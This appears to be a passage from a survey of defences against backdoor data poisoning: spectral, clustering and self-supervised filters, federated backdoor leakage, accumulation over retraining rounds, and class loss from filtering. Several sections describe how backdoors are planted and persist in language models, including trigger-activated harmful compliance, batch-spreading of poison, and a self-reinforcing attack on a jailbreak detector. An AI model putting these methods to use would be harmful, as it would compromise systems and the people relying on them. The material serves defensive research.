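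- **Exclusionary reclassification.** The operator trains a new model without the suspect cluster and lets it classify the missing samples. It should give clean samples their own label and poisoned samples the label of the class they came from. This test worked best in the experiments, but it costs another training run.

On handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the clusters separated poisoned from clean samples almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues also relabelled the poisoned samples with their original classes and continued training. On a digit dataset with 33% poison, this removed the backdoor in 14 epochs, compared with 80 for training from scratch.

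### SPECTRE

Spectral signatures can fail when some difference among clean samples produces more variation than the poison does. For example, pictures of speed-limit signs might differ more in lighting than in whether the signs carry a yellow square. The direction of greatest variation then tracks lighting, and the filter deletes dark pictures.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, address this by first estimating how the clean samples alone would vary. They use a robust estimator, a statistical method that limits the influence of outliers, to obtain a mean $\hat\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ from the contaminated class. They then whiten the representations:

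$$\tilde h_i=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h_i-\hat\mu).$$

Whitening rescales the data so that clean samples vary about equally in every direction. Much higher variance in any direction then probably comes from poison. SPECTRE scores each sample with the quantum entropy score from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019), which is $\tilde h_i^{\top}U\tilde h_i$ when the whitened data are centred at zero. The matrix $U$ gives more weight to directions with high variance, so the score can catch outliers that lie in several directions at once. The operator must again supply a bound on the share of poison.

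The covariance estimate must be robust because an ordinary covariance matrix includes the variance that the poison adds, so whitening with it equalizes the variance in the poison's direction along with all the others. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a case in which the filter fails to lower the poison's share of the data if it whitens with the ordinary matrix or does not whiten at all.

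Hayase and colleagues claim that SPECTRE completely removes the backdoor whenever one of the benchmark attacks succeeds. However, *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), an independent study of attacks on a technique that condenses a large dataset into a small synthetic one, found SPECTRE unreliable across datasets, even when it was given the target class. Backdoors can also get past SPECTRE over many rounds of federated training.

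### How the older filters hold up

All three methods remain in use, mostly as baselines for newer defences. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still applies spectral scores in federated training. But in later tests, the two methods from 2018 failed under several conditions.

How well these filters work depends on the type of trigger. Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022) compared the two filters on CIFAR-10 in *Training Set Cleansing of Backdoor Poisoning by Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, using 1,000 poisoned images, or 5,000 for the warping attack. They gave both filters the target class, and also gave spectral signatures the number of poisoned images. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after filtering and retraining.

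| Trigger | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 98.4% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Blended patch | 99.9% | 1.7% | 49.9% |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 99.9% | 100% | 97.4% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 67.6% | 68.9% | 63.5% |

Their explanation is that a small patch leaves most of the original object visible, so the representation still resembles the object's true class. When the trigger is spread over the whole image, the network can place poisoned images close to genuine images of the target class.

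An attacker can also create that overlap deliberately. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reported an attack that spectral signatures mostly missed, soon after Chen and colleagues had seen no obvious way around their clustering method. The attacked class contained 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The filter was given the attacked class and could flag 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it flagged none of the poisoned ones.

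These filters can also fail when too much of the dataset is poisoned. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested both filters on CIFAR-10 with a small network and a single type of trigger. Clustering found 92% of the poisoned images when they made up 1% of the dataset and 96% at 5%. At 10%, it found none, and the spectral score ranked poisoned images barely above clean ones, even though the backdoor worked 97% of the time.

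Ten per cent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, as many as the target class already had, so half of that class was poison. Tamang's version of clustering flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the class, so it probably flags nothing when the split is even. Tamang doesn't explain why the spectral method failed, but Tran and colleagues' formulas suggest a cause. The average clean sample is $p\lVert\Delta\rVert$ from the class mean, and the average poisoned sample is $(1-p)\lVert\Delta\rVert$ away. These distances are equal at $p=\tfrac12$, so a squared distance cannot separate the groups.

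Tamang also ran the filters on clean data, and in two of five runs on CIFAR-10, clustering flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images. Each count is only about 3% of the dataset, but the counts are consistent with a single class losing about 35% of its images in one run and 30% in the other. A 35% cut-off makes this error more likely, since Chen and colleagues had already seen clean classes split 30/70. The study is a single-author preprint, but it shows how a filter can damage a class even in a round with no attack.

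### Representations learned without labels

The filters above get their representations from a network trained on the poisoned labels. Wang, Karami and colleagues instead use self-supervised learning, which ignores the labels and is also the first stage of DBD. Their network learns to give two altered copies of the same image, such as two crops, similar representations, so the wrong label on a poisoned stop sign should differ from the labels of the images whose representations are closest to it.

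The filter keeps an image only if its label is the most common one among its nearest neighbours, with the number of neighbours set to half the size of a class. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images poisoned by a small patch, it kept 89% of the clean images and 3.2% of the poisoned ones. Despite this poison recall of about 97%, the roughly 32 poisoned images that remained were enough for an attack success rate of 68.9%.

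Wang, Karami and colleagues therefore added relabelling. If the neighbours disagree strongly enough with an image's label, the image goes back into the training set with the neighbours' label. Many poisoned stop signs return with the correct label but still carry the square, so the network learns to ignore the square. The ASR fell to 4.2%, and was below 5% for the other three triggers in the table. Clean accuracy under the patch attack was 92.4%, compared with 94.2% without a defence. They report that the method also withstands an attacker who knows exactly how it works.

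*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar filter for speech. The experiments used a public dataset of 85,511 one-second recordings in 12 classes: ten command words, a small class of silence and noise, and a class of miscellaneous words that makes up 63% of the data. In the main attack, the attacker added a quiet clap to about 5,400 recordings of miscellaneous words and labeled them "left". This altered only 6% of the dataset, but it made 60% of the "left" class poison because that class had only 3,577 genuine recordings.

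The two older filters, activation clustering and spectral signatures, failed here, with an attack success rate above 99%. Activation clustering removed 4% of the poison and 24% of the clean data, and spectral signatures removed 70% of the poison and 43% of the clean data. Thebaud and colleagues suggest that the high share of poison and the nature of the trigger, a sound laid over speech, contributed to the failures.

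Their own filter learns representations without labels, sorts the recordings into 1,000 clusters and keeps only those with the most common label in their cluster. It then uses the recordings it kept to find a projection that separates the classes better, and clusters everything again. The poisoned recordings still sounded like various words, so most of them landed in clusters where "left" was a minority label. The filter removed 99.7% of them.

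### Filtering every class or only one

In the main attack, two-thirds of the recordings the speech filter flagged were labeled "left". Thebaud and colleagues therefore tried a second version of the filter, which assumes that the attacker has targeted only one class. It picks the class that looks most suspicious and deletes flagged recordings only from that class.

| Situation | Clean data lost, all classes | Clean data lost, one class | ASR, all classes | ASR, one class |
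|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main attack | 5.50% | 0.26% | 0.25% | 5.15% |
| Source class "no" instead of miscellaneous words | 5.4% | 1.47% | 0.25% | 97.53% |
| Louder clap | 5.83% | 1.45% | 99.51% | 100% |
| No poison | 5.45% | 1.39% | – | – |

In the main attack, the assumption reduced the loss of clean data from roughly 4,400 recordings to 200. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 94.9%, the accuracy a perfect filter would achieve. Losing less clean data matters even more when a model is retrained repeatedly, because filtering every class removes over 5% of the clean data in each round, with or without an attack.

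The filter can pick the wrong class, as it did in the second row. Only about 300 recordings were poisoned, too few for the target class to stand out, so the filter picked another class and left all the poison in place. The loss of clean data is close to 1.4% in each of the last three rows, which suggests that the filter chose the same unpoisoned class each time, probably the large one.

Neither version of the filter stopped the attack that used the louder clap. Filtering every class removed only 0.02% of the poisoned recordings, perhaps because a loud clap dominates the representation, so the poisoned recordings form their own clusters, where "left" is the majority label.

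Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025), in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, propose testing each class before filtering it. They train a very simple image classifier that should learn little except the trigger. For each class, they compare the 20 images it classifies most confidently with those it classifies least confidently. If a single pixel influences the two groups very differently, they treat the class as suspect and reconstruct a candidate trigger. They paste the candidate onto images of other classes and reject it if too few of those images change to the suspect class. The test gives the operator evidence for choosing a class and allows for several attacked classes. But it assumes a small, fixed trigger, so it would not suit attacks that vary the trigger from image to image.

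### Checking samples with other models

An operator can also judge new samples with models trained on separate data. Dolejš and colleagues simulate a malware pipeline that admits a file only if three such classifiers agree on its label. The attacker adds harmless material to malware until their own classifier mistakes it for a benign program, hoping the pipeline will store it with the label "benign". Because the attack uses no trigger, the study measures how much malware the retrained detector misses instead of an attack success rate (ASR).

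Against the heaviest alterations, the three classifiers together stopped 95.6% of the poisoned files. The classifier that examines file structure caught 94.2% on its own, while the one for byte statistics caught 25.0% and the one for strings and libraries caught 18.4%. The filter also removed 15.5% of the clean files, a much larger share than the speech filter removed.

Dolejš and colleagues added altered malware to a detector's training set with the label "benign", and the most lightly altered files did more damage than the most heavily altered ones. The detector originally missed 5.3% of malware. It missed 6.9% after training with the heaviest alterations and 14.0% with the lightest, even though the lightest attack supplied less than half as much poison. They suggest that lightly altered files lie closer to the detector's decision boundary. A heavily altered file looks unlike ordinary malware,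 so the detector can learn to classify it as benign without changing how it classifies other files. A lightly altered file still looks like ordinary malware, so the false label also affects how the detector classifies similar files.

The damage may be smaller than it seems. The retrained detector also used a stricter threshold, which probably explains part of the lost recall. Its false alarms fell from 3.2% to 0.9%, and its ability to rank malware above benign files, measured across all thresholds, was almost unchanged. It is also uncertain how many lightly altered files would get through. The 95.6% applies only to the heaviest attack, and Dolejš and colleagues describe the kind of change used in the lightest attack as easy for the structural classifier to detect.

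### Fine-tuning data for language models

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE all compare samples that share a label. Fine-tuning data for a chatbot have no such labels, because each prompt comes with a written answer and few answers are identical.

The operator could treat the whole dataset as one class, but spectral separation would then be harder to guarantee. Poison that makes up 5% of one of ten equal classes makes up only 0.5% of the merged data, so the guarantee requires about three times the distance. The greater variety of the merged samples increases the required distance further. Grouping the data by topic would help only if the attacker kept the poison within one topic.

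*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the algorithm of Tran and colleagues to the training data of models that process code. The attacks it examines reached an attack success rate of 100% when as little as 1% of the data was poisoned. The filter still works label by label, so it is easier to apply to classification tasks than to free-form answers.

*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, AAAI 2026) scores texts without using class labels. One part of the score measures how far a text's representation lies from the average of known clean texts, using the three layers that best separate the classes. The other part measures how the representation changes from layer to layer, and rises if one direction dominates those changes. The operator needs clean texts to calibrate both parts, and sets the threshold so that about 5% of clean texts fail.

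DUP screens the inputs of a model that is already trained, so its results do not directly show how well it would clean fine-tuning data. Hu and colleagues tested it on sentiment and news-topic classification, with four language models of up to about 3 billion parameters. On average, it missed 6.3% of triggered texts and rejected 5.9% of clean ones. They also report that it resists attacks designed to make the representations of triggered texts look normal. Its results were less consistent when the trigger was a sentence structure rather than particular words. With BERT, an older and smaller language model, it missed 44% of those texts.

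## Why a backdoor can survive many rounds of filtering

Most of the filters described so far let some poison through. In a single training run, this often does little harm, as with the 57 poisoned images that got past Tran and colleagues' filter. But if an operator retrains every week, new poison gets through every week, and it can build up in the stored data, the model's weights, or both.

### Counting the survivors

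Suppose each retraining round brings 10,000 new samples, 100 of them poisoned, and the filter removes 95% of the poisoned samples. Five survive each round. If the operator adds the retained samples to a pool and never filters them again, the pool contains 250 poisoned samples after 50 rounds. Their share of the pool stays the same, however. If the filter deletes no clean samples, that share is about 0.05% after both the first round (5 of 9,905) and the fiftieth (250 of 495,250).

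The operator could instead filter the whole pool again in every round. Let $m$ be the number of new poisoned samples per round, $r$ the poison recall, and $S_t$ the number of poisoned samples in the pool after round $t$. If the filter's errors are independent from one pass to the next, then on average

$$S_t=(1-r)(S_{t-1}+m),$$

which settles at $m(1-r)/r$, or about 5.3 samples here. A poisoned sample that slips through once has only a 5% chance of slipping through the next pass.

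Independence between passes is a strong assumption, because a filter that misses a poisoned sample that looks clean will probably miss it again. In the extreme case, the filter misses the same samples on every pass, and the pool gains five poisoned samples per round, just as it would without refiltering.

Most real filters probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the filter can never detect two of the 100 new poisoned samples in each round, and misses about three of the other 98 by chance. Recall on new samples is still 95%, but after 50 rounds of refiltering, the pool contains about 103 poisoned samples, 100 of them undetectable. The operator can't tell which of these cases applies from one round's recall.

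| Policy | Poison in pool, round 1 | Round 10 | Round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter new samples only | 5 | 50 | 250 |
| Filter new samples only, keep the last ten rounds | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Refilter everything, independent errors | 5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Refilter everything, two undetectable samples per round | 5 | 23 | 103 |
| Refilter everything, same samples missed every time | 5 | 50 | 250 |

If the errors come from chance in training, training a new scoring model from random weights in each round should make them more independent. It won't help against poison that looks clean to any such model. Each pass can also delete clean samples. If each one deleted 5% of the remaining clean samples at random, only about 8% of the first round's clean samples would be left after 50 passes.

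If an operator fine-tunes only on each round's new data, poisoned samples don't accumulate in a training pool, but the model still trains on 250 of them over 50 rounds.

### Backdoor leakage in federated training

Wang and colleagues, who coined the term "backdoor leakage", measured this build-up in a model's weights during federated training with 50 clients in each round. The journal version of their paper is *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2023).

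One of their datasets was a ten-class subset of EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. About 3,400 clients held roughly 100 images each. The attacker wanted the model to classify sevens as ones whenever a small black square appeared in the bottom right corner. Each malicious client had ten altered images and otherwise followed the protocol. For CIFAR-10, 500 clients held 100 images each, and the attacker wanted the model to classify horses as automobiles when the same square appeared.

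They compared eight existing defences, not all of which are filters:

- **Noise adding** adds random noise to the updates.
- **Norm clipping** limits the size of each update. The table below combines it with noise.
- **RFA** replaces the average of the updates with their geometric median, which a few extreme updates can't shift far.
- **Multi-Krum** keeps only updates that lie close to most of their neighbours, here 20 of the 50.
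- **FoolsGold** gives each client its own learning rate, based on how similar the clients' contributions are.
- **FLAME** clusters the models, then clips them and adds noise.
- **CRFL** clips and adds noise during training, then uses 500 noisy copies of the model for prediction.
- **SPECTRE**, the filter based on robust covariance estimation, appears in two versions, one for gradients and one for average representations.

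In the longest experiments, the attacker controlled 3% of the clients and training ran for 12,000 rounds. On EMNIST and CIFAR-10, the ASR eventually approached 100% under all of these defences. It approached about 85% on CIFAR-100 and 70% on Tiny-ImageNet. SPECTRE delayed the backdoor longest on EMNIST.

Wang and colleagues also tested much larger malicious fractions in shorter runs, with 1,200 rounds on EMNIST. The table gives the ASR at the end of training. The EMNIST column covers all four fractions together because their results barely differed.

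| Defence | EMNIST, 15–45% malicious | CIFAR-10, 15% | CIFAR-10, 25% | CIFAR-10, 35% | CIFAR-10, 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise adding | 100% | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.9% | 92.1% |
| Clipping and noise | 100% | 91.4% | 92.5% | 92.8% | 93.4% |
| RFA | 100% | 93.5% | 95.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 100% | 92.5% | 92.0% | 92.2% | 93.0% |
| FoolsGold | 99.7–100% | 89.7% | 90.4% | 91.6% | 91.4% |
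| FLAME | 100% | 93.3% | 92.7% | 92.9% | 93.3% |
| CRFL | 98.7–99.0% | 88.4% | 87.3% | 89.0% | 88.9% |
| SPECTRE, gradients | 99.5–100% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 91.4% | 91.9% |
| SPECTRE, representations | 99.0–100% | 75.8% | 88.3% | 89.3% | 90.9% |

The lowest ASR for an existing defence was 75.8%, while Wang and colleagues' own defence, which periodically restarts a second model, stayed below 19% throughout. The existing defences failed even though those that need an estimate of the malicious fraction had the true value, which a real operator would not know. RFA and SPECTRE still ended with an ASR above 99% when each client held one real person's handwriting instead of a random mix.

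In these experiments, unlike the retraining rounds in the worked example, the clients' data did not change. Over 12,000 rounds, the server would have returned to each EMNIST client about 180 times, so the model was trained repeatedly on the same few poisoned images. The results show that weak but persistent exposure can build up a backdoor despite a defence, but not how many rounds of new data this would take. The experiments also carried the model's weights forward from round to round, which an operator who trains a new model from scratch every month does not do.

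### How fast the model learns the backdoor

On EMNIST with 3% malicious clients, the model learned the backdoor more slowly than the main task. It reached 99% accuracy on ordinary digits while the attack success rate was still at most 1%. With 25% malicious clients, it learned the backdoor first.

The malicious fraction is the share of clients that are malicious, and the poisoned share of the images is much smaller. Each client has ten images of each digit, and each malicious client has ten more altered sevens. If 3% of clients are malicious, about 0.3% of all images are poisoned, and about 3% of those labelled "1". If 25% are malicious, about 2.4% of all images are poisoned, and 20% of those labelled "1". Poison then has far more influence on each update, and the square is easy to learn because it never changes.

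This helps explain why some loss filters are designed for poison that has a high loss early in training and others for poison that has a low loss. ABL relies on the model learning the poison first, as the model did here with 25% malicious clients. In Guo and colleagues' tests, ABL missed nearly all of a patch attack's poison when the poisoned share was about as low as in the 3% setting here.

A filter that removes most of the poison can slow the model's learning of the backdoor. In a single run, the operator can then stop training after the model has learned the main task but before it learns the backdoor. In continuous training, another round follows, starting from the weights the last round produced and bringing a few more malicious updates. A filter that misses some of these updates may therefore only delay the backdoor.

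### Count or share?

In the worked example, the number of surviving poisoned samples grows while their share stays constant. The fiftieth model would therefore be more vulnerable than the first only if the number itself matters, and the best evidence that it does comes from language models.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each main model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. A successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

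The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked on every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model. The backdoors also appeared at similar stages of training, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The ASR depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, and somewhat on how they were spread out. When many poisoned samples appeared in the same batch, the attack needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned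 data, and that the same number of samples produces fewer such updates when they are bunched together. If so, putting a small amount of poison in each of many batches could be an efficient way to plant a backdoor.

The pattern also held for fine-tuning, which is closer to what most operators do. Here the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that included the trigger. For a given number of poisoned samples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the attack success rate. A smaller set of experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results.

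A likely reason is that clean samples do not contain the trigger. The model learns nothing from them about how to respond to it, so adding more of them does little to contradict the backdoor. The cover samples discussed earlier do contradict it, because they pair the trigger with correct labels.

250 is not a general threshold, and the worked example reaches the same figure by coincidence. Souly and colleagues tested a few simple behaviours, did not filter the data, and put all the poison into one training run. They leave open whether more complex backdoors would need more samples. In image classification, the number of surviving poisoned images predicts attack success poorly when the attack and the network change. About 32 surviving images gave an ASR of 68.9% after the self-supervised filter in the previous section, while about 73 gave 1.2% after HARVEY.

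The evidence suggests that, for a given model and attack, an operator should count the poisoned samples the model has trained on since its last fresh start, because that total can keep growing even if the poisoned share of the data stays constant.

### What later clean training does to a backdoor

The number of poisoned examples would matter less if later training on clean data removed their effect. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on poisoned data until the language-switching backdoor had an attack success rate close to 100%, then trained it on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. They tested only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

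In another experiment, they inserted five batches of pure poison near the end of Pythia's training schedule of 143,000 batches. During the clean training that followed, the ASR fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, quickly at first and then slowly. The clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Immediately after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated it, but this soon became rare, which would make the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

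Their results on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, are more encouraging. The backdoors they planted in pretraining did not survive post-training. But they used fairly small models and supervised fine-tuning, and they caution that they did not assess realistic safety training. They also cite earlier work in which backdoors in larger models did survive.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether backdoors in Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 models survive several rounds of clean fine-tuning. Representative earlier attacks lost 50–70% of their effectiveness. An attack designed to persist kept over 99%, with no new poison after the model's release. Cui and colleagues also report that fine-tuning methods meant to prevent forgetting can help preserve a backdoor, which is a concern for operators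 who mix old data into each round to maintain accuracy.

The attacker in that study trains the model and publishes it for others to download, which gives them far more control than someone who only contributes data would have. The 99% figure therefore applies most directly to an operator whose starting model came from an untrusted source. It is not evidence that poison in an ordinary data feed would persist equally well.

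Both studies stopped adding poison before measuring how long the backdoor lasted. When a model is retrained repeatedly, more poison may arrive in every round. The backdoor then grows or fades depending on whether the poisoned examples that pass the filter strengthen it faster than clean training weakens it. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) studies this competition between malicious and honest updates in decentralised training, where outside providers do the computation.

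### When the scoring model already has the backdoor

Many operators score new samples with the deployed model or one fine-tuned from it. If that model has already learned the backdoor, its scores for new poisoned samples change, and the effect depends on the type of filter.

A filter that removes high-loss samples can fail completely, because a backdoored model has a very low loss on new poison. The filter would keep a stop sign with a yellow square and the label "speed limit", and be more likely to delete a genuine speed-limit sign in fog. Filters that check whether the label matches the model's prediction have the same problem, because the backdoored model predicts the false label.

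The problem is worse if the model also assigns the labels, as Piet and colleagues' jailbreak detector did. Suppose such a detector has a backdoor that makes it classify any prompt with the trigger as harmless. The attacker could preserve the backdoor just by sending more jailbreaks that contain the trigger, because the detector would label them harmless and the next detector would learn from those labels.

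A backdoored scoring model can help a filter that removes low-loss samples, as it does in HARVEY. But a deployed model also has a low loss on most ordinary samples, so the filter may not be able to separate them from poison.

A well-learned backdoor can also help filters that compare representations, since it tends to separate poisoned samples from clean ones. Wang and colleagues found some support for this when they changed the data distribution during training. SPECTRE did better with representations from a network that had already converged on unfiltered data, including the poison, than when they applied it every round to a network restarted every 400 rounds. The researchers attribute the improvement to waiting for convergence, but the two procedures also stopped training at different points, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scoring model.

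However, if poison leaks through slowly, the model could go many rounds with the backdoor only partly learned, which is when Tran and colleagues' filter missed the most poison.

An operator can break the feedback loop by scoring samples with models trained on separate, trusted data, as in the malware pipeline with three classifiers. A new scoring model started from random weights doesn't inherit the backdoor either, but if the operator trains it on the accumulated pool, it can learn the backdoor from poisoned samples that passed earlier filtering.

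### What theory promises about filtering

*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) proves a theorem which informally means that, under certain assumptions, filtering is nearly equivalent to robust generalisation. Robust generalisation here means learning a model that classifies new inputs correctly with or without the trigger. A method that solves either problem therefore also gives a way to solve the other.

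If a filter removes enough poison, the operator can train on the remaining data and get a robust model. The operator can also use a robust model to filter out poison. For example, dirty-label poison might label a stop sign with a yellow square as "speed limit". A robust model would still classify it as a stop sign, so the operator can delete the samples where the model's output differs from the label. This check would not find clean-label poison, because the model's output would match those labels.

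The theorem does not give a way to calculate ASR from poison recall, so it cannot be used to show that a filter with 95% recall has removed enough poison. It also applies only to a single training set. A filter could remove enough poison from each round's data to make that round safe on its own, but the poison left over from 50 rounds could still be enough in total to plant a backdoor.

Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how much poison the SPECTRE filter leaves behind. If the malicious fraction is $\alpha$, SPECTRE reduces it to at most a constant times $\alpha^3$ with high probability, given enough clients. The proof assumes that clean and poisoned representations follow two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions that lie far enough apart. They also prove that a simple two-layer network trained on the remaining data can still classify triggered inputs correctly if the poisoned fraction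 is at most $1/(4(L-1))$, where $L$ is the number of classes. For ten classes, the limit is about 2.8%. This second guarantee holds only if the operator stops training after a set number of steps, so it does not extend to a model that keeps training round after round.

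## How filtering can strip whole classes of clean data

A filter that runs in every retraining round also deletes clean samples in every round, often more from some classes than from others. In the traffic-sign example, the filter kept 98% of the clean stop signs but only 60% of the clean speed-limit signs. An operator with plenty of data could probably tolerate the deletions if they were spread evenly over the classes.

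### One threshold for classes with different losses

Some classes are harder to learn than others, even when all have the same number of samples. *RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026), a study of how to train on less data to save computing time, reports that cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 build up higher losses than other classes. A filter that removes samples above one loss threshold for the whole dataset will therefore delete more images of cats and dogs than of ships.

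A small difference in typical loss between classes can greatly change how much clean data the filter removes, because the threshold sits at the edge of the distribution. Suppose the clean losses in each class follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in an easy class, and a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3 in a hard one. A threshold of 0.8 then removes 0.6% of the clean examples in the easy class and 25% of those in the hard class.

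Filters such as ABL that remove low-loss samples have the opposite problem and may strip the easy classes. Hassan and colleagues warn of this for methods that keep only high-error samples, which can lose classes with consistently low errors if they discard most of the data.

One remedy is to compare each loss with others in the same class. *Dynamical Label Augmentation and Calibration for Noisy Electronic Health Records* (2025) does this with

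$$\tilde\ell=\frac{\ell-\mu_c}{\sigma_c},$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the losses in class $c$. In the example above, a threshold of 2 on this scale removes about 2% of both classes. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) compared four ways of setting thresholds and got the best accuracy with a separate one for each class, which it credits to less uneven selection.

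Both of these studies deal with accidental label errors. A backdoor attacker puts all the poison into one class, and comparing that class's samples only with each other can let more of it through. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) reports that when the second stage of its method selected low-loss samples class by class, more of the target class's poison entered the supposedly clean set, and the defence could no longer suppress the backdoor.

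### Rare classes

A network that has seen few examples of a class tends to give that class low probabilities, so even its clean samples have high losses. *Learning from Long-Tailed Noisy Data with Sample Selection and Balanced Loss* (2022) measured this after ten epochs of training on a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes and some wrong labels. Within each class, mislabelled images tended to have higher losses than correctly labelled ones, as a high-loss filter requires. But images wrongly labelled as the largest class tended to have lower losses than correctly labelled images of the smallest class, so no single threshold can remove those mislabelled images and keep the smallest class's clean ones. Dirty-label poison aimed at a common class would create the same problem.

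Scores based on only a few samples are also unreliable, so Alex and colleagues expect BaDLoss to flag too much of the small classes. Filters that compare a sample's label with those of its nearest neighbours can run out of neighbours from the same class. A class with ten samples can supply at most nine of an image's 50 nearest neighbours, so the vote will often go against the image's label even when the label is right. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) tested a filter of this kind on classes of unequal size. Detection was worst when the target class was modestly under-represented, so an operator can't assume that only the smallest classes are affected.

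### Rare groups inside a class

A filter can also delete a whole group within a class while the figures for the class as a whole look normal. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji et al., 2026) measured this for a privacy filter, which removes samples that the network is likely to memorise. Otherwise, an outsider could infer from the model that those samples were in the training data. Its purpose is not to catch backdoors, but like many poison filters, it looks for samples that stand out from the rest of their class.

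The filter was tested on ColoredMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in two classes, even and odd. Most even digits are red and most odd digits are blue, but a minority in each class has the other colour. The table shows how much of each group the filter removed.

| Majority colour's share of each class | Even, majority | Even, minority | Odd, majority | Odd, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 1.2% | 100% | 1.1% | 100% |
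| 95% | 0.3% | 27.6% | 0.6% | 21.4% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 12.2% | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| 75% | 0.8% | 4.3% | 1.1% | 3.2% |

The filter removes the same number of samples from each class and, judging by these rates, it removed about 1.7% of each class in every row. In the first row, the minority made up 0.5% of its class, so the filter could delete all of it with most of its removals left over, while the class as a whole kept about 98% of its samples. In the last row, blue digits made up a quarter of the even class but almost two-thirds of the even digits that the filter removed.

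Modi and colleagues argue that this bias is hard to avoid in any method that limits memorisation. They trained networks without the filter and measured how easily an observer could tell whether a particular image had been in the training data, on a scale where 0 means not at all. The score was 1.145 for an image from a minority group and 0.043 for one from a majority group. All of these results come from single training runs, not repeated retraining.

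### Clean samples that resemble the poison

The clean samples most easily confused with poison usually come from the target class, which is why HARVEY needed a correction stage.

In graph data, the confusion can extend to an entire class. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LoSplit*, studied graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. These models compute each node's output partly from its neighbours' features, a step known as message passing. The models fit poisoned nodes early, much as image models do with many poisoned images. But message passing also changes the model's outputs for the nodes around them, and the loss of the whole target class drifts unstably. A filter that removes low-loss samples could then remove the class's clean nodes along with the poisoned ones. Jin and colleagues say this drift makes the methods developed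 for images ineffective on graphs.

Their own method, LoSplit, first identifies the target class. It normalises the losses in each epoch, then chooses an epoch and a splitting point that separate the poisoned nodes from the rest. Like HARVEY, it uses reverse cross-entropy, which widened the gap between the two groups in their experiments. LoSplit then gives the suspected nodes random labels, rather than deleting them, and trains the network away from the attacker's label. On graphs without poison, Jin and colleagues report almost no false positives and almost no loss of accuracy. This is reassuring for rounds without an attack, but the target class's clean nodes are most at risk during an attack.

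Clean samples that a filter rejects by mistake are often difficult ones. The filter in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (2023) rejected an average of 3.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images across five attacks. The model misclassified most of these images anyway, so rejecting them hardly affected accuracy. Removing such images from training data is more of a concern, because the images a model gets wrong are the ones it can still learn from.

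### A possible feedback between rounds

The causes described so far can act in a single round. Over several rounds, they may reinforce each other:

1. The filter removes an unusually large share of a hard or rare class.
2. The operator trains the next model on what is left, and it fits that class worse.
3. If the operator scores samples with this model, or with a new one trained on the same depleted data, the class's losses rise relative to the others.
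4. The next filter removes an even larger share of the class.

Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*. They tested ten methods for training on mislabelled medical images, including some that repeatedly select low-loss samples and train on those. They report that unequal class sizes affected how well these selection methods worked, and their proposed improvement includes a separate selection threshold for each class. They studied labelling errors, not attacks, and the selection took place within one training run.

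None of the studies discussed here measured class retention over several filtered retraining rounds, so the feedback between rounds is an inference from its separate steps. It might be weak, because once a filter has deleted the hardest samples of a class, the remaining ones are easier and may have ordinary losses. A large network can also memorise a small class if it trains long enough, which lowers the losses on the samples it has seen.

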